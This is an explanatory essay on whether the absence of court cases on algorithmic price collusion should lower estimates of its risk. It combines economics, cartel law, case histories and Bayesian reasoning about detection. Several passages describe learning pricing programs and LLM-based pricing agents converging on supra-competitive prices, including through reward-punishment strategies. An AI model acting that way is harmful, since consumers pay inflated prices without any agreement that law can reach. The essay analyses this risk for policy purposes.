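# Whether the absence of empirical evidence of algorithmic collusion in real markets should count against the risk

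## What algorithmic collusion is and which evidence is missing

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing algorithms, which are programs that set or recommend firms' prices, keep prices above the competitive level. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used such programs for decades, but concern about them is more recent. *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) attributes much of that concern to a 2016 book, *Virtual Competition*. In it, the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke warned that pricing programs would make cartels easier to run, and that self-learning programs might eventually learn to collude without being instructed to.

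Economists have observed learning programs collude in simulated markets, but no court or competition authority is known to have ruled that this has happened in a real one. Whether the lack of a ruling is a reason to worry less depends on exactly what evidence is missing. "Algorithmic collusion" covers several different things, and the evidence for some of them is solid.

### Competitive, supra-competitive and monopoly prices

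Suppose two shops sell similar headphones, which cost each shop €10 a pair. Each shop's weekly sales equal 22, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. A shop that raises its price by €1 loses two sales a week, and its rival gains one.

If each shop chooses the price that earns it the most given what the other charges, both charge €14, and each sells eight pairs and earns €32 a week. This is the competitive price, because neither shop can earn more by changing its price alone. It is €4 above cost, so a comfortable margin does not prove collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, makes the same point about real markets, where firms that don't coordinate can still have enough market power to price above cost.

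If one owner bought both shops, they would charge €16, sell six pairs in each shop and earn €36 from each. This €16 is the monopoly price, and a well-run cartel charges it too, as the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp notes in *Algorithmic price fixing*. Any price above €14 is supra-competitive.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €14 | €14 | €32 | €32 |
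| €15 | €15 | €35 | €35 |
| €16 | €16 | €36 | €36 |
| €14.50 | €16 | €40.50 | €27 |

At €15 the shops already have three quarters of the extra profit, so colluding firms can miss the best price by a fair amount and still do well. Their real difficulty is the incentive to undercut each other. Once both charge €16, both know that either can drop to €14.50 and earn €40.50 at the other's expense (bottom row).

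A reward-punishment strategy removes the temptation to undercut. Suppose each shop charges €16 as long as the other does, but both charge €14 for two weeks after any undercutting. A shop that undercuts then earns an extra €4.50 once, but earns €4 less in each of the next two weeks. That leaves it worse off if it values next week's profit nearly as much as this week's. One week of punishment would be too little. The threat is also believable, because €14 is each shop's best price when the other charges €14.

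Harrington defines collusion by this mechanism and treats the high price as its result. He points out that a government price floor can also push prices above the competitive level, and nobody would call that collusion. The distinction matters for algorithms because a program might charge €15 after misjudging demand, with no threat behind the price. Harrington's definition excludes that case, even though the customer pays the same €15 as under collusion, while the broader usage common in policy documents includes it.

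### Why cartel law requires an agreement

The shops could reach €16 by talking to each other, which is explicit collusion and is prohibited by cartel law. They could also reach it without talking, if each keeps its price up because it expects the other to do the same and fears how the other would respond to a cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. It costs buyers just as much but is generally lawful.

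In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts have interpreted all three terms as requiring an agreement, which judges have described as a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Harrington observes that plaintiffs who persuade a court have almost always had evidence that the firms communicated.

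European law prohibits agreements and also "concerted practices". Henrik Morch, a competition lawyer, says in Financier Worldwide's *Q&A* (2026) that the threshold is deliberately low and that a meeting of minds that removes uncertainty about what the other firm will do is enough, without a formal agreement. There still has to be some contact between the firms. According to *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a note by the OECD secretariat, firms in the EU may adapt to what their rivals do, or to what they expect rivals to do, provided each decides independently.

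The standard defence of this legal gap is that a court can hardly devise a remedy for tacit collusion, not that tacit collusion is harmless. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, argued in 1988 that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to set prices while ignoring how its competitors will react. Harrington adds that tacit collusion is hard to prove. When one petrol station raises its price and the next one follows, both may be passing on a rise in the price of crude oil, or the first may have been inviting the second to collude. The prices would look the same in either case, and an investigator cannot observe the managers' intentions.

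Klein argues that investigators can in principle inspect a program's pricing strategy, which would weaken both Breyer's objection and the problem of proof. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) goes further and develops a theory under which US antitrust law already covers tacit collusion by algorithms, though it concedes that most scholars see a gap in liability. If most scholars are right, court records are a poor place to look for such collusion, because prosecutors do not usually bring cases over legal conduct.

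### What pricing programs can and cannot do

The simplest pricing programs follow fixed rules, such as matching the cheapest rival but never going below €11. *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), from Canada's Competition Bureau, gives the example of a music memorabilia seller whose program raises the price once the number of buyers passes a set level. It explains that the program learns nothing from the result and that only a person can change the rule. A seller who wants such a program to collude has to write the collusion into its rules.

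Other programs estimate how sales respond to price and then pick the price that maximises profit in the current period, which Klein calls static optimisation. Such a program ignores next week's profit and the rival's reaction, so it cannot learn to threaten retaliation. In the headphone market, a well-built one should settle at about €14, but a badly built one may not. Klein cites research in which programs that left competitors out of their model of demand gradually raised prices above the competitive level. He thinks this could matter in practice because commercial software often tracks only rivals' offers of the identical product, not close substitutes.

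A third design learns from long-run payoffs. The program tries out prices, records what follows, and moves towards whatever has earned the most over time, including through the effect of its own price on the rival's later prices. Researchers mostly use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. If the situation includes last week's prices, the program can represent a strategy such as "€16 if the other shop charged €16, otherwise €14", though it may never learn that strategy. None of this requires advanced AI. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) notes that learning algorithms in pricing are often far simpler than the deep learning behind modern systems.

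The newest pricing agents are built on large language models. A firm gives a general-purpose model its sales data and a written instruction, for instance to maximise profit, and the model returns a price. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites simulations in which such agents converged on prices above the competitive level, and the results varied with the wording of the instruction. It also cites work suggesting that agents collude less when they are more numerous and more varied.

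It is hard to say how many firms use each design, and a firm with "algorithmic pricing" may well have no software that could learn to collude. According to Werner (2025), most pricing algorithms have been rule-based, with a recent move towards self-learning ones. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) gathered surveys from 2015 to 2021, in which a substantial minority of firms used software to track rivals' prices, but only a small share of those firms let a program change their own prices automatically. Those figures are old, and the Competition Bureau counted more than 60 companies selling price-optimisation services in Canada alone in 2025. But when Italy's competition authority looked at airline pricing on routes to Sicily and Sardinia in 2024, it found mostly rules and human control, even though the industry has long used computerised pricing.

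### Software that carries out a human cartel

People can agree to fix prices and use a program to carry out the agreement. The best-known example involves David Topkins, who was a director at a California company that sold posters and framed art through Amazon Marketplace, Amazon's platform for outside sellers. The company and several competitors used off-the-shelf software that collected rivals' prices for a product and applied the rules each seller had set.

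According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *Information* (2015), Topkins and people at rival firms discussed the prices of certain posters, agreed to fix them, and agreed to use specific pricing algorithms to coordinate the changes. Topkins then wrote code that made his company's software follow the agreement. The conspiracy ran from about September 2013 to January 2014 and was small. In the department's *Plea Agreement* (2015), the two sides put the affected sales at $575,000, and prosecutors agreed to recommend a $20,000 fine. The case was the department's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed at online commerce, according to the press release *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*.

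In a closely similar British case, two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site. The CMA found that the arrangement lasted from March 2011 to July 2015. An internal GB eye e-mail recorded that Trod had "agreed not to undercut us on Amazon and I have agreed to reciprocate". The firms used repricing software to carry out the agreement and stayed in contact to resolve problems with it. The CMA's *Amazon Marketplace online sellers fined £160k for price-fixing* reports that GB eye avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

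So there are proven cases of algorithmic collusion in this sense, and nobody disputes that the conduct is illegal. But the proof came from people, and Klein describes the decisive evidence as old-fashioned incriminating e-mail. Without the e-mails and the confession, an investigator would have had only two sellers whose prices moved together.

### Software that rivals share

Competitors may also get their prices from the same supplier. If both headphone shops license one program and the supplier can see both shops' sales, the supplier can work out the €16 price directly, without the program learning anything about retaliation or the shops speaking to each other. Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the supplier as the hub.

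The legality of sellers' use of a shared pricing supplier depends on what they have agreed to. According to Hovenkamp, the line in US law is roughly that sellers who send private data to a supplier and get market information back are exchanging information, which is often lawful, but they are fixing prices if each of them commits to charging the price the supplier recommends.

The evidence for this route consists largely of litigation and statistical studies. Some cases have been resolved, including one in which Spanish estate agencies coordinated through shared brokerage software. The biggest dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. In a filing against the property manager Willow Bridge, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) alleged that landlords had agreed with RealPage to align their pricing by licensing programs that run on their pooled private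 data. Settlements do not establish whether these allegations are true. The *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), for example, resolved the claims against another defendant without a trial or a finding on any issue of fact or law. Among the statistical studies, the OECD's 2023 note singles out research on German petrol stations, where margins rose after competing stations adopted pricing software. The note treats this as a sign that a common supplier may be the most pressing danger. The same research is often cited as evidence that programs learn to collude by themselves, but it can hardly settle both points.

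### Independent algorithms that learn

In autonomous algorithmic collusion, independent algorithms learn to keep prices high without being told to, and without any agreement or communication between the firms. Harrington imagines two online booksellers whose managers each buy a learning program. Neither manager knows that the other has bought one, or understands how the program works. Profits dip a little while the programs experiment, then prices and profits rise, so both managers keep their programs. The managers never communicate and the programs don't come from a shared supplier. On the usual reading of the law, nobody has done anything wrong.

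Harrington assumed that this could happen and left open how easily it would happen in markets as complicated as real ones. Simulations have since given that assumption a good deal of support, but cases have not followed. In 2023 the OECD's secretariat wrote that it knew of no cases involving autonomous tacit collusion. In its 2025 note, which draws on public information up to July of that year, it still called the risk hypothetical and reported that many authorities find it hard to judge because cases are lacking. In March 2026 the CMA listed a fair number of theoretical papers and experiments but only "a few" studies of real markets, and saw no overall consensus.

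A careful field study could fill the gap just as a court ruling could. It would have to show that prices were above the competitive level, that the firms' programs were learning and not merely following rules, and that the firms had neither agreed on anything nor used a common supplier that could have coordinated them. Even the price comparison is difficult. An outsider who sees both headphone shops charging €15 cannot tell from that alone whether the price is above the competitive level. To know that the competitive price is €14, the outsider needs the shops' costs and a decent estimate of how their customers respond to prices, and the shops have no reason to share either.

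### Two questions about the missing evidence

People who argue about this gap often mix two questions. The first is whether the absence of cases makes autonomous collusion less probable, which depends on how likely it is that the collusion, if it existed, would have come to light by now. The second is whether competition authorities should wait for proof before they act. That depends on the probability of collusion, but also on the harm from condemning innocent conduct and the harm from letting harmful conduct continue.

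A judgment about how likely autonomous collusion is does not determine which policy to adopt. An official who thinks it unlikely might still require firms to keep records of what their pricing programs did, because records cost little to keep and would be useful if the official were wrong. Another who thinks it quite likely might oppose a ban on learning programs, since the same programs can lower firms' costs and help small sellers enter a market. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel has called algorithmic collusion fundamentally unimportant for antitrust law, partly because litigation over it is close to non-existent. Klein answers that "an absence of proof is not the same as a proof of absence". This reply concerns only probability, so an authority could accept it and still not know whether to act.

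## The argument from missing cases and how much it can show

In 2020 Schrepel, in *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*, used the lack of cases to argue for leaving the subject alone. He could find no figure for how often algorithmic collusion happens, whether in competition authorities' publications, the expert reports written for them or the OECD's papers. He searched the legal database Westlaw for cases that mentioned both algorithms and Section 1 of the Sherman Act and got 13, hardly any of which concerned collusion by algorithm. A search for the phrase "algorithmic collusion" found none. Google Scholar listed 141 academic articles on the subject since the start of 2017.

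Schrepel attributed the mismatch to publication bias and admitted that his own article partly reflected it. He thought academics were writing about a fashionable topic and that their interest was leading authorities to misdirect resources. He advised authorities to focus on conduct whose harm to consumers they could already measure, and wanted researchers to quantify algorithmic collusion before anyone proposed drastic changes to the law.

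Publication bias normally has a narrower meaning, which is that journals prefer studies that find an effect, so the published record exaggerates it. Schrepel gives no evidence of this bias. The number of articles on algorithmic collusion doesn't show whether such collusion is common or rare. If the narrower bias does exist here, it is a reason to trust the few field studies that report high margins somewhat less, since studies that found nothing may have gone unpublished. But it is also a reason to take the shortage of such studies more seriously, because an economist who found learning programs colluding in a real market would have little trouble publishing the result.

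Schrepel also argued that algorithmic collusion would be unimportant even if it were common, because it would be an old practice carried out by more elegant means. He thought it would make collusion harder to detect and raise the question of who is liable, but he expected lawyers and authorities to cope with both problems.

Schrepel's argument depends heavily on that expectation. In the same article, he calls for urgent work on collusion through blockchains, which are databases shared among many computers that no single participant can alter or shut down. He concedes that nobody has measured how often this happens either. He considers the work urgent because he thinks cartel law would be mostly ineffective against such collusion, and he wants authorities to study it before it becomes visible. So Schrepel dismisses a risk for lack of cases only when he is also confident that existing law can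 deal with it. Most scholars do not share that confidence about tacit collusion between independent programs.

Two years later Schrepel (2022) made the point more cautiously in *Algorithmic Collusion in Just One Graphic*. He restricted the term to collusion that computers themselves decide on and carry out, and said he knew of no such case. He wrote that either the practice was very uncommon, in which case authorities were wasting scarce resources on it, or they were failing to detect it. To find out whether they were missing it, they would have to invest in computational antitrust, the use of data analysis to find breaches of competition law. This added a call for better detection to his 2020 advice, which was mainly that authorities should turn their attention elsewhere.

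### The replies from Klein and from Ezrachi and Stucke

Klein answered the 2020 article within months. He thought collusion through software was so easy and profitable that the small number of cases was "perhaps even suspicious". He doubted that the Topkins poster cartel was unique, and suggested that firms might have become better at evading detection. He also noted that software can sustain a tacit understanding, which is hard to document or prosecute. Sellers clearly have some interest in this. Klein quotes RepricerExpress, a pricing tool for online sellers, which advised its customers to avoid price wars and offered features to help them do so.

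All of this concerns people who use software to keep prices high. Klein was much more guarded about programs that learn to collude by themselves. Q-learning needs many periods of costly experimentation, and the program may have to learn again when a competitor enters or demand shifts. He concluded that any immediate concern about truly autonomous collusion would be overblown. But he did not think the obstacles were permanent, because a firm could train its program in a simulated market before letting it set real prices, or carry over what it had learned about one product to another.

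Klein and Schrepel disagreed less about autonomous collusion in 2020 than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither thought it was widespread. Klein's claim was about what pricing software might do in the future, so a search of court records from before 2020 can do little to test it.

In *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke argue that tacit collusion through algorithms may remain both unchallenged and undetected, so we should expect an absence of cases. It would go unchallenged because courts accept that rivals can arrive at the same high price independently. They cite a case in which the European Commission found that music collecting societies had colluded to divide the market by country. The EU's General Court annulled the finding because the Commission had not ruled out that each society had made its own decision for ordinary business reasons.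 Tacit collusion could go undetected because, when algorithms set most prices in a market, an authority may have no comparable market without them to show what the price would otherwise have been.

Ezrachi and Stucke expect algorithmic collusion in certain markets, not all. These are concentrated markets with similar products, where sellers can watch each other's prices and retaliate quickly, buyers make frequent small purchases and have little bargaining power, and new competitors find it hard to enter. They also distinguish two routes to collusion. Managers can already program software to follow a rival's price increases and punish its cuts, and Ezrachi and Stucke think this is likely in suitable markets. They say much is still uncertain about self-learning programs, but they take early simulations as a reason for concern.

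Some economists, including Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis, doubt that either route would produce much collusion, because repeated competition allows many collusive outcomes and firms have to settle on one. In laboratory experiments, groups of three or more sellers have found this very difficult without talking to each other. Ezrachi and Stucke answer that experimental subjects interact for a few hours, while real firms watch each other for years. They also point to Chile, where margins rose by 10% on average after the government made petrol stations post their prices on a public website in 2012. That result is hard to explain if silent collusion is impossible.

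Much of their case, however, rests on legal doctrine. American and European courts have assumed for decades that tacit collusion happens without communication, and authorities block mergers on the same assumption. This shows what judges are prepared to believe, but it doesn't measure how often tacit collusion occurs. The Chilean study is better evidence, but it is about the effect of publishing prices and doesn't depend on learning programs. The doctrine and the study both make tacit collusion in general more plausible, but extending that conclusion to self-learning programs requires evidence about the programs.

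### What has appeared since 2020

Klein ended his article by listing what was missing: more cases about people colluding through software, market studies by authorities, and academic research on real prices. Some of each has since appeared, including the RealPage litigation, the Italian study of airline pricing and the research on German petrol stations.

Schrepel's statement that nobody had quantified the problem is therefore out of date for algorithmic collusion in the broad sense. The evidence has changed much less under the narrower definition he adopted in 2022, so the argument from missing cases can still be made against the risk of autonomous collusion.

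### When missing evidence counts

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Logic textbooks have treated this as a fallacy since John Locke's time. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, disagreed. He found that people use such arguments properly in many kinds of practical conversation, although he also discussed abuses such as the Salem witch trials. Science has respectable examples too. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) discusses one of Walton's, which starts from the premise that nobody has proved the chemical quintozene harmful to humans.

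An argument from missing cases depends on the premise, often left unstated, that someone looked for cases and would probably have found them if they existed. A shopkeeper who sees no refunds on the till roll can conclude that nobody got one, because the till prints every refund. But a lack of complaints doesn't show that every customer was happy, because many unhappy customers just leave.

*A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) describes the textbook examples of that argument as weak rather than unsound. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) argues that the strength of other supposed fallacies also depends on their content. If they are right, neither side in the debate about algorithmic collusion can win by naming a fallacy. "There are no cases, so there is no problem" may be a good argument or a bad one, and so may the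 reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

The history of that slogan bears this out. Its earliest known appearance in print, in 1895, credits it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued from missing evidence. Some colleagues believed that the sea had once covered large parts of Britain and that drifting ice had dropped foreign boulders there as it melted. Bell objected that such a sea would have left traces all over the country, and that geologists had found hardly any. His argument was consistent with the slogan because he had a reason to expect the traces. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, calls this the Probabilistic View, which holds that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis when the hypothesis made finding the evidence highly likely.

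### The calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far missing evidence should move someone. In its odds form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or two thirds. The hypothesis here is that autonomous algorithmic collusion exists in some real market. The evidence is that nobody has yet produced a recognised case.

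The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that collusion, if it existed, would have produced recognised evidence by now. If collusion exists, the probability of silence is therefore 1 − *d*. If it doesn't exist, and nobody raises a false alarm, silence is certain and has a probability of 1. The rule then becomes:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − *d*)

If the starting probability is 40%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the detection probability is 50%, finding no cases lowers the odds from two thirds to one third, which is a probability of 25%.

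Suppose autonomous collusion exists in 40 of 100 possible worlds, and somebody has found it in 20 of those 40. Nobody has found it in our world, so ours must be one of the other 80. Collusion exists in 20 of those 80, so the probability that it exists in our world falls from 40% to 25%.

| Probability before | After silence, *d* = 10% | After silence, *d* = 50% | After silence, *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
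| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | 37.5% | 25% | 6% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

If the probability of detection is 10%, the absence of known cases is very weak evidence, and someone who initially put the risk at 40% should barely change their estimate. If it is 90%, the same person should lower their estimate to about 6%, and Schrepel's advice to spend the money elsewhere starts to look sensible. The initial estimate also matters. Someone who started at 80% and gives the authorities a 90% chance of detecting collusion still ends up more worried than someone who started at 40% and gives them a 50% chance. People who agree about the record can therefore disagree about the risk, and it helps to find out whether they differ on the initial estimate or the probability of detection.

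Schrepel's Westlaw search is very weak evidence about whether learning programs collude tacitly. Even if many had been doing so in 2020, the search would very likely still have found nothing, because the conduct was probably lawful and few people would have sued over it. The search is better evidence about firms that agree to fix prices and use software to do it, since prosecutors and customers do bring cases over that. The broader question is how likely other kinds of evidence were to appear by now, and the answer may differ between court rulings and economists' studies.

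Silence is slightly weaker evidence if we drop the assumption that there are no false alarms. Suppose that, even without collusion, there was a 10% chance that some authority or researcher would by now have wrongly announced a case. The probability of silence without collusion is then 90%, and with *d* at 50%, the starting figure of 40% falls to 27% instead of 25%. If false alarms were as likely as true detections, silence would not change the starting figure.

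*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a similar case in medicine, a trial that compared a drug with an injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result if there was a worthwhile difference between the treatments, the same chance that trials conventionally have when the treatments are equally good. A negative result was therefore about as likely whether or not the treatments differed. The researchers concluded that the two were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

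Altman and Bland also show how a series of inconclusive studies can mislead. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack, only five found a statistically significant effect. Researchers who pooled all 24 found that the treatment cut deaths by 22%. Doctors had been slow to appreciate its value because most of the trials, viewed individually, looked like failures. Anyone counting inconclusive studies of pricing software could make the same mistake. A study of one town's petrol prices might be too small to find collusion that a pooled analysis would reveal.

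### How common collusion could be after a clean search

An authority has to consider how common autonomous collusion might be, as well as whether it exists at all. Surgeons face a similar problem when none of their patients has had a feared complication. For such cases, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula often called the rule of three. If the complication has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*.

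The rule estimates the highest complication rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If the true rate is *p*, one patient escapes the complication with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* patients all escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*.

Suppose economists tested 30 markets for autonomous collusion, using tests that could not miss it, and found none. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/30, or 10%, and the exact calculation gives 9.5%. The results would still be compatible with collusion in nearly one market in ten.

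Real tests would not be perfect. If each one detects only three cases in ten, then finding no cases in 30 markets limits the rate of detectable collusion to 9.5%, but the actual rate could be as high as 9.5% divided by 0.3, or about 32%. With five markets, even perfect tests would leave the limit at 45%, and tests that detect three cases in ten would set no limit at all. To get the limit down to 1%, economists would need to find no cases in about 300 perfect tests, or about 1,000 of the weaker kind. The published studies of pricing algorithms in real markets fall far short of these numbers, and some of them report raised margins, so they don't amount to a clean record.

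These limits also assume that the tested markets resemble the rest. Economists tend to study markets whose prices they can easily collect. They often choose petrol because many governments require stations to publish their prices. If published prices also make collusion easier, finding no collusion in petrol would be reassuring about markets where prices are less visible. Finding none in a market that nobody thought prone to collusion would be much less reassuring. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises people reviewing medical studies to ask, when a study reports no harmful events, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

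After 30 clean and perfect tests, the upper limit of 9.5% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data. The true rate is probably much lower, so the limit should not be treated as an estimate. Someone who initially considered every rate from zero to 100% equally likely should now expect a rate of about 3%. Other supposedly neutral starting points give different answers, and one common choice gives about half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit out of caution may lead to worse decisions when the figure goes into further calculations. It recommends using everything one knows about the subject and working with the whole range of uncertainty. The same problem occurs in drug safety, where, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three can make some side effects that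 were not seen in trials appear more frequent than they are.

Finding no algorithmic collusion in 30 markets establishes neither a sceptic's claim that it doesn't happen nor an alarmed official's claim that it happens in a tenth of markets.

### Never, rarely or not yet

People who cite the lack of cases may be making quite different claims, and the lack of cases supports some of them much better than others. Suppose again that economists have tested 30 markets for autonomous collusion and found none. The table shows how probable that result is under four hypotheses.

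| Hypothesis | If the tests are perfect | If each test catches three cases in ten |
|---|---|---|
| It never happens | 100% | 100% |
| It happens in 1% of markets | 74% | 91% |
| It happens in 20% of markets | 0.1% | 16% |
| It does not happen yet, but will with later software | 100% | 100% |

Thirty perfect tests that found no collusion would nearly rule out the hypothesis that a fifth of markets are affected. Thirty weaker tests would count heavily against it without ruling it out. Neither set of tests would count much against the hypothesis that one market in a hundred is affected, and distinguishing that rate from zero would require testing far more markets. A 1% rate might still matter a good deal if the affected markets were large ones, such as groceries or air travel.

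The absence of known cases cannot distinguish "it never happens" from "not yet", because both predict that absence with certainty. It does make "not yet" more probable, because it weakens the competing hypotheses that collusion is already here. If someone started by giving each of the four hypotheses a probability of 25%, 30 perfect tests that found no collusion would raise "not yet" to about 36%. Those results should reduce that person's worry about today's market, but not about the future.

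Klein's position was close to "not yet". He thought immediate concern was overblown but expected the practical obstacles to be solvable. Ezrachi and Stucke also placed self-learning collusion mostly in the future. Years without reported cases involving software that follows fixed rules do not count against either view, because such software cannot learn to collude. The relevant evidence is what learning programs do in simulations, whether those results carry over to real markets, and how many firms have started to use such programs.

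The absence of cases can eventually count against a prediction that later software will collude, provided that someone specifies what "later" means. If learning programs came to set prices in many concentrated markets, and competent investigators examined those markets for several years and found no collusion, that would be evidence against the prediction. Its proponents could postpone it again, but they would have to explain what had changed.

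### Whether the hypothesis can be tested at all

A sceptic may complain that no evidence could count against the hypothesis, since any cases found would show that autonomous collusion exists and a lack of cases would be taken to show that it is well hidden. Klein's remark that the lack of cases is "perhaps even suspicious" invites this complaint, although he was writing about people colluding through software.

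Taken literally, the remark can't be right about whether collusion exists. If finding a case would make collusion more probable, then failing to find one must make it less probable, if only slightly, so it can't also be evidence for collusion. The lack of known cases can, however, change which sort of collusion is likely, if there is any.

Suppose that in 20 of the 40 worlds with collusion, out of the earlier 100, current law and methods will never detect it, while in the other 20 it has a 10% chance of being detected each year. After six years without a detected case, all 20 of the first group remain but only about 11 of the second. The probability of collusion has fallen from 40% to 34%. But if there is collusion, it is now almost twice as likely to be the permanently hidden kind as the detectable kind, which is a defensible version of Klein's suspicion.

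The example also shows that the sceptic's complaint is partly right. However long we go without finding a case, the 20 worlds with hidden collusion remain, so the probability of collusion can't fall below 20 in 80, or 25%. That floor comes entirely from the assumption that half of all collusion is undetectable. Anyone who makes such an assumption needs an independent argument for it, because it limits how far missing cases can count against the hypothesis. For court rulings, one such argument is that the conduct is probably lawful.

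The same argument does not apply to other kinds of test. If two programs are holding prices up by threat of punishment, making one of them cut its price should cause the other to cut too, and both should later return to the high price. If the other program doesn't react, the high price has a different cause, such as a mistaken estimate of demand. Ezrachi and Stucke report a simulation in which economists ran this test on Q-learning programs and saw both the punishment and the return. Ezrachi and Stucke propose that authorities build "algorithmic collusion incubators", simulated markets in which officials can study when programs collude and what stops them. They also want authorities to examine how programs in actual use responded when a competitor entered or left the market. A negative result from tests like these would be evidence against autonomous collusion, because the tests could well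 have detected it.

So the hypothesis is testable, but its supporters can still make it untestable by explaining away every negative result after the fact. Geologists have faced a similar temptation in debating when the earth's plates began to move, a date on which they disagree by billions of years. Blueschist, a rock thought to form only where one plate slides under another, is missing from rocks older than about a billion years. Some geologists infer that the plates were not moving before then. Those who favour an earlier date must explain the absence. Perhaps the blueschist eroded, or perhaps a hotter earth prevented it from forming, and other geologists can investigate either suggestion.

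Brewer uses this dispute to defend what he calls the Pragmatic View. He argues that researchers are right to treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence, even where nobody could have strongly expected to find the evidence, because doing so leads them to investigate the assumptions on which the hypothesis depends. That seems a reasonable way to organise research, but it doesn't raise the detection probability, so an official who has to estimate the risk today should still use the calculation above.

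Brewer's approach, applied to pricing software, would require people who believe in hidden collusion to say what is hiding it. They might say that the law doesn't cover it, that outsiders can't see firms' costs, or that few researchers have had access to the programs, and an investigator can check each of these. Schrepel asked for something similar in 2022, when he said that finding out whether collusion was going undetected would take investment in better detection. His 2020 advice is harder to reconcile with this approach. An authority that stops looking because it has found nothing becomes less likely to detect collusion, so its later lack of findings is weaker evidence against collusion than the lack of findings that persuaded it to stop.

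## How likely it is that existing collusion would have been noticed

Autonomous collusion is noticed only if several things happen in the same market. Rival firms have to use programs that can learn, and those programs have to affect what customers pay. Someone then has to study the prices with good enough data, and other people have to accept that the cause is learned collusion rather than, for example, a shared supplier or a rise in costs.

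Estimating the probability of detection means assuming that collusion exists, so the first two conditions already hold in at least one market. Adoption still matters because it limits how many markets could be colluding and for how long, and investigators have more chances to detect collusion when it occurs in more markets.

### How many firms use pricing programs

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) made an early count of sellers using pricing programs in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*. They collected prices for 1,641 best-selling products over four months in 2014 and 2015. They assumed that a program changes prices more often than a person would and keeps them tied to someone else's price, such as the lowest on offer. According to the OECD, they found at least 500 sellers, or 2.4% of those in their data, who were very likely using such programs.

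Those sellers probably mattered more than their number suggests. Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, note that these sellers won Amazon's "Buy Box" more often than others did. Shoppers use this panel to add an item to the basket, and 80 to 90% of sales go through it. But a seller can track the lowest price with a one-line rule, so the count doesn't show that any of the 500 programs could learn. The count could also have missed a learning program whose prices did not closely follow anyone else's.

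Official surveys give higher figures, mostly from small samples of firms that sell online. The table uses results that the OECD collected.

| Survey | Firms | Use software to track rivals' prices | Use software to set or recommend prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU retailers, 2015–16 | 1,051 | 33% | 11% |
| Denmark, 2019 | 106 | no figure | 17% |
| Netherlands, 2019 | 2,125 | no figure | 6% |
| Portugal, 2019 | 38 | 37% | 8% |
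| Norway, 2020 | 51 | 55% | 20% |
| Singapore, 2020–21 | 64 | no figure | 12.5% |

The last column still overstates how often software controls prices. In Denmark, the 17% represents 18 of 106 firms, and only about six of those let a program control prices directly. More of the 18 used programs that recommended a price for a person to approve. A manager who often overrules the program may disrupt any pattern it has learned, though one who accepts every recommendation hardly changes the outcome.

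More recent figures are even higher. The Bank of England surveyed more than 1,600 British firms in the three months to January 2026 for *This time it's personal*. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England Examines How Global Financial and Lending Strategies Impact UK* (2026) reports that 21% already used prices that respond to market conditions, and that the firms expected this share to reach 31% within a year. However, fixed rules can also produce such prices.

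Firms seldom say whether they use AI to set prices, so Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, looked at job advertisements that combined AI and pricing. They found that larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt the technology. A job advertisement doesn't show what the new employee went on to build, but the result suggests that adoption is higher in markets that a few large firms dominate, where collusion is also easiest.

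None of these figures measures how many programs can learn a reward-punishment strategy. Nazzini and Henderson list five machine-learning repricing services for online sellers, but the suppliers typically don't disclose their methods, and "machine learning" may mean only a better forecast of demand. Norway's competition authority found little use of AI among the firms it surveyed in 2020. In 2025 Canada's Competition Bureau was still asking the public whether AI-driven pricing programs were more common than rule-based ones.

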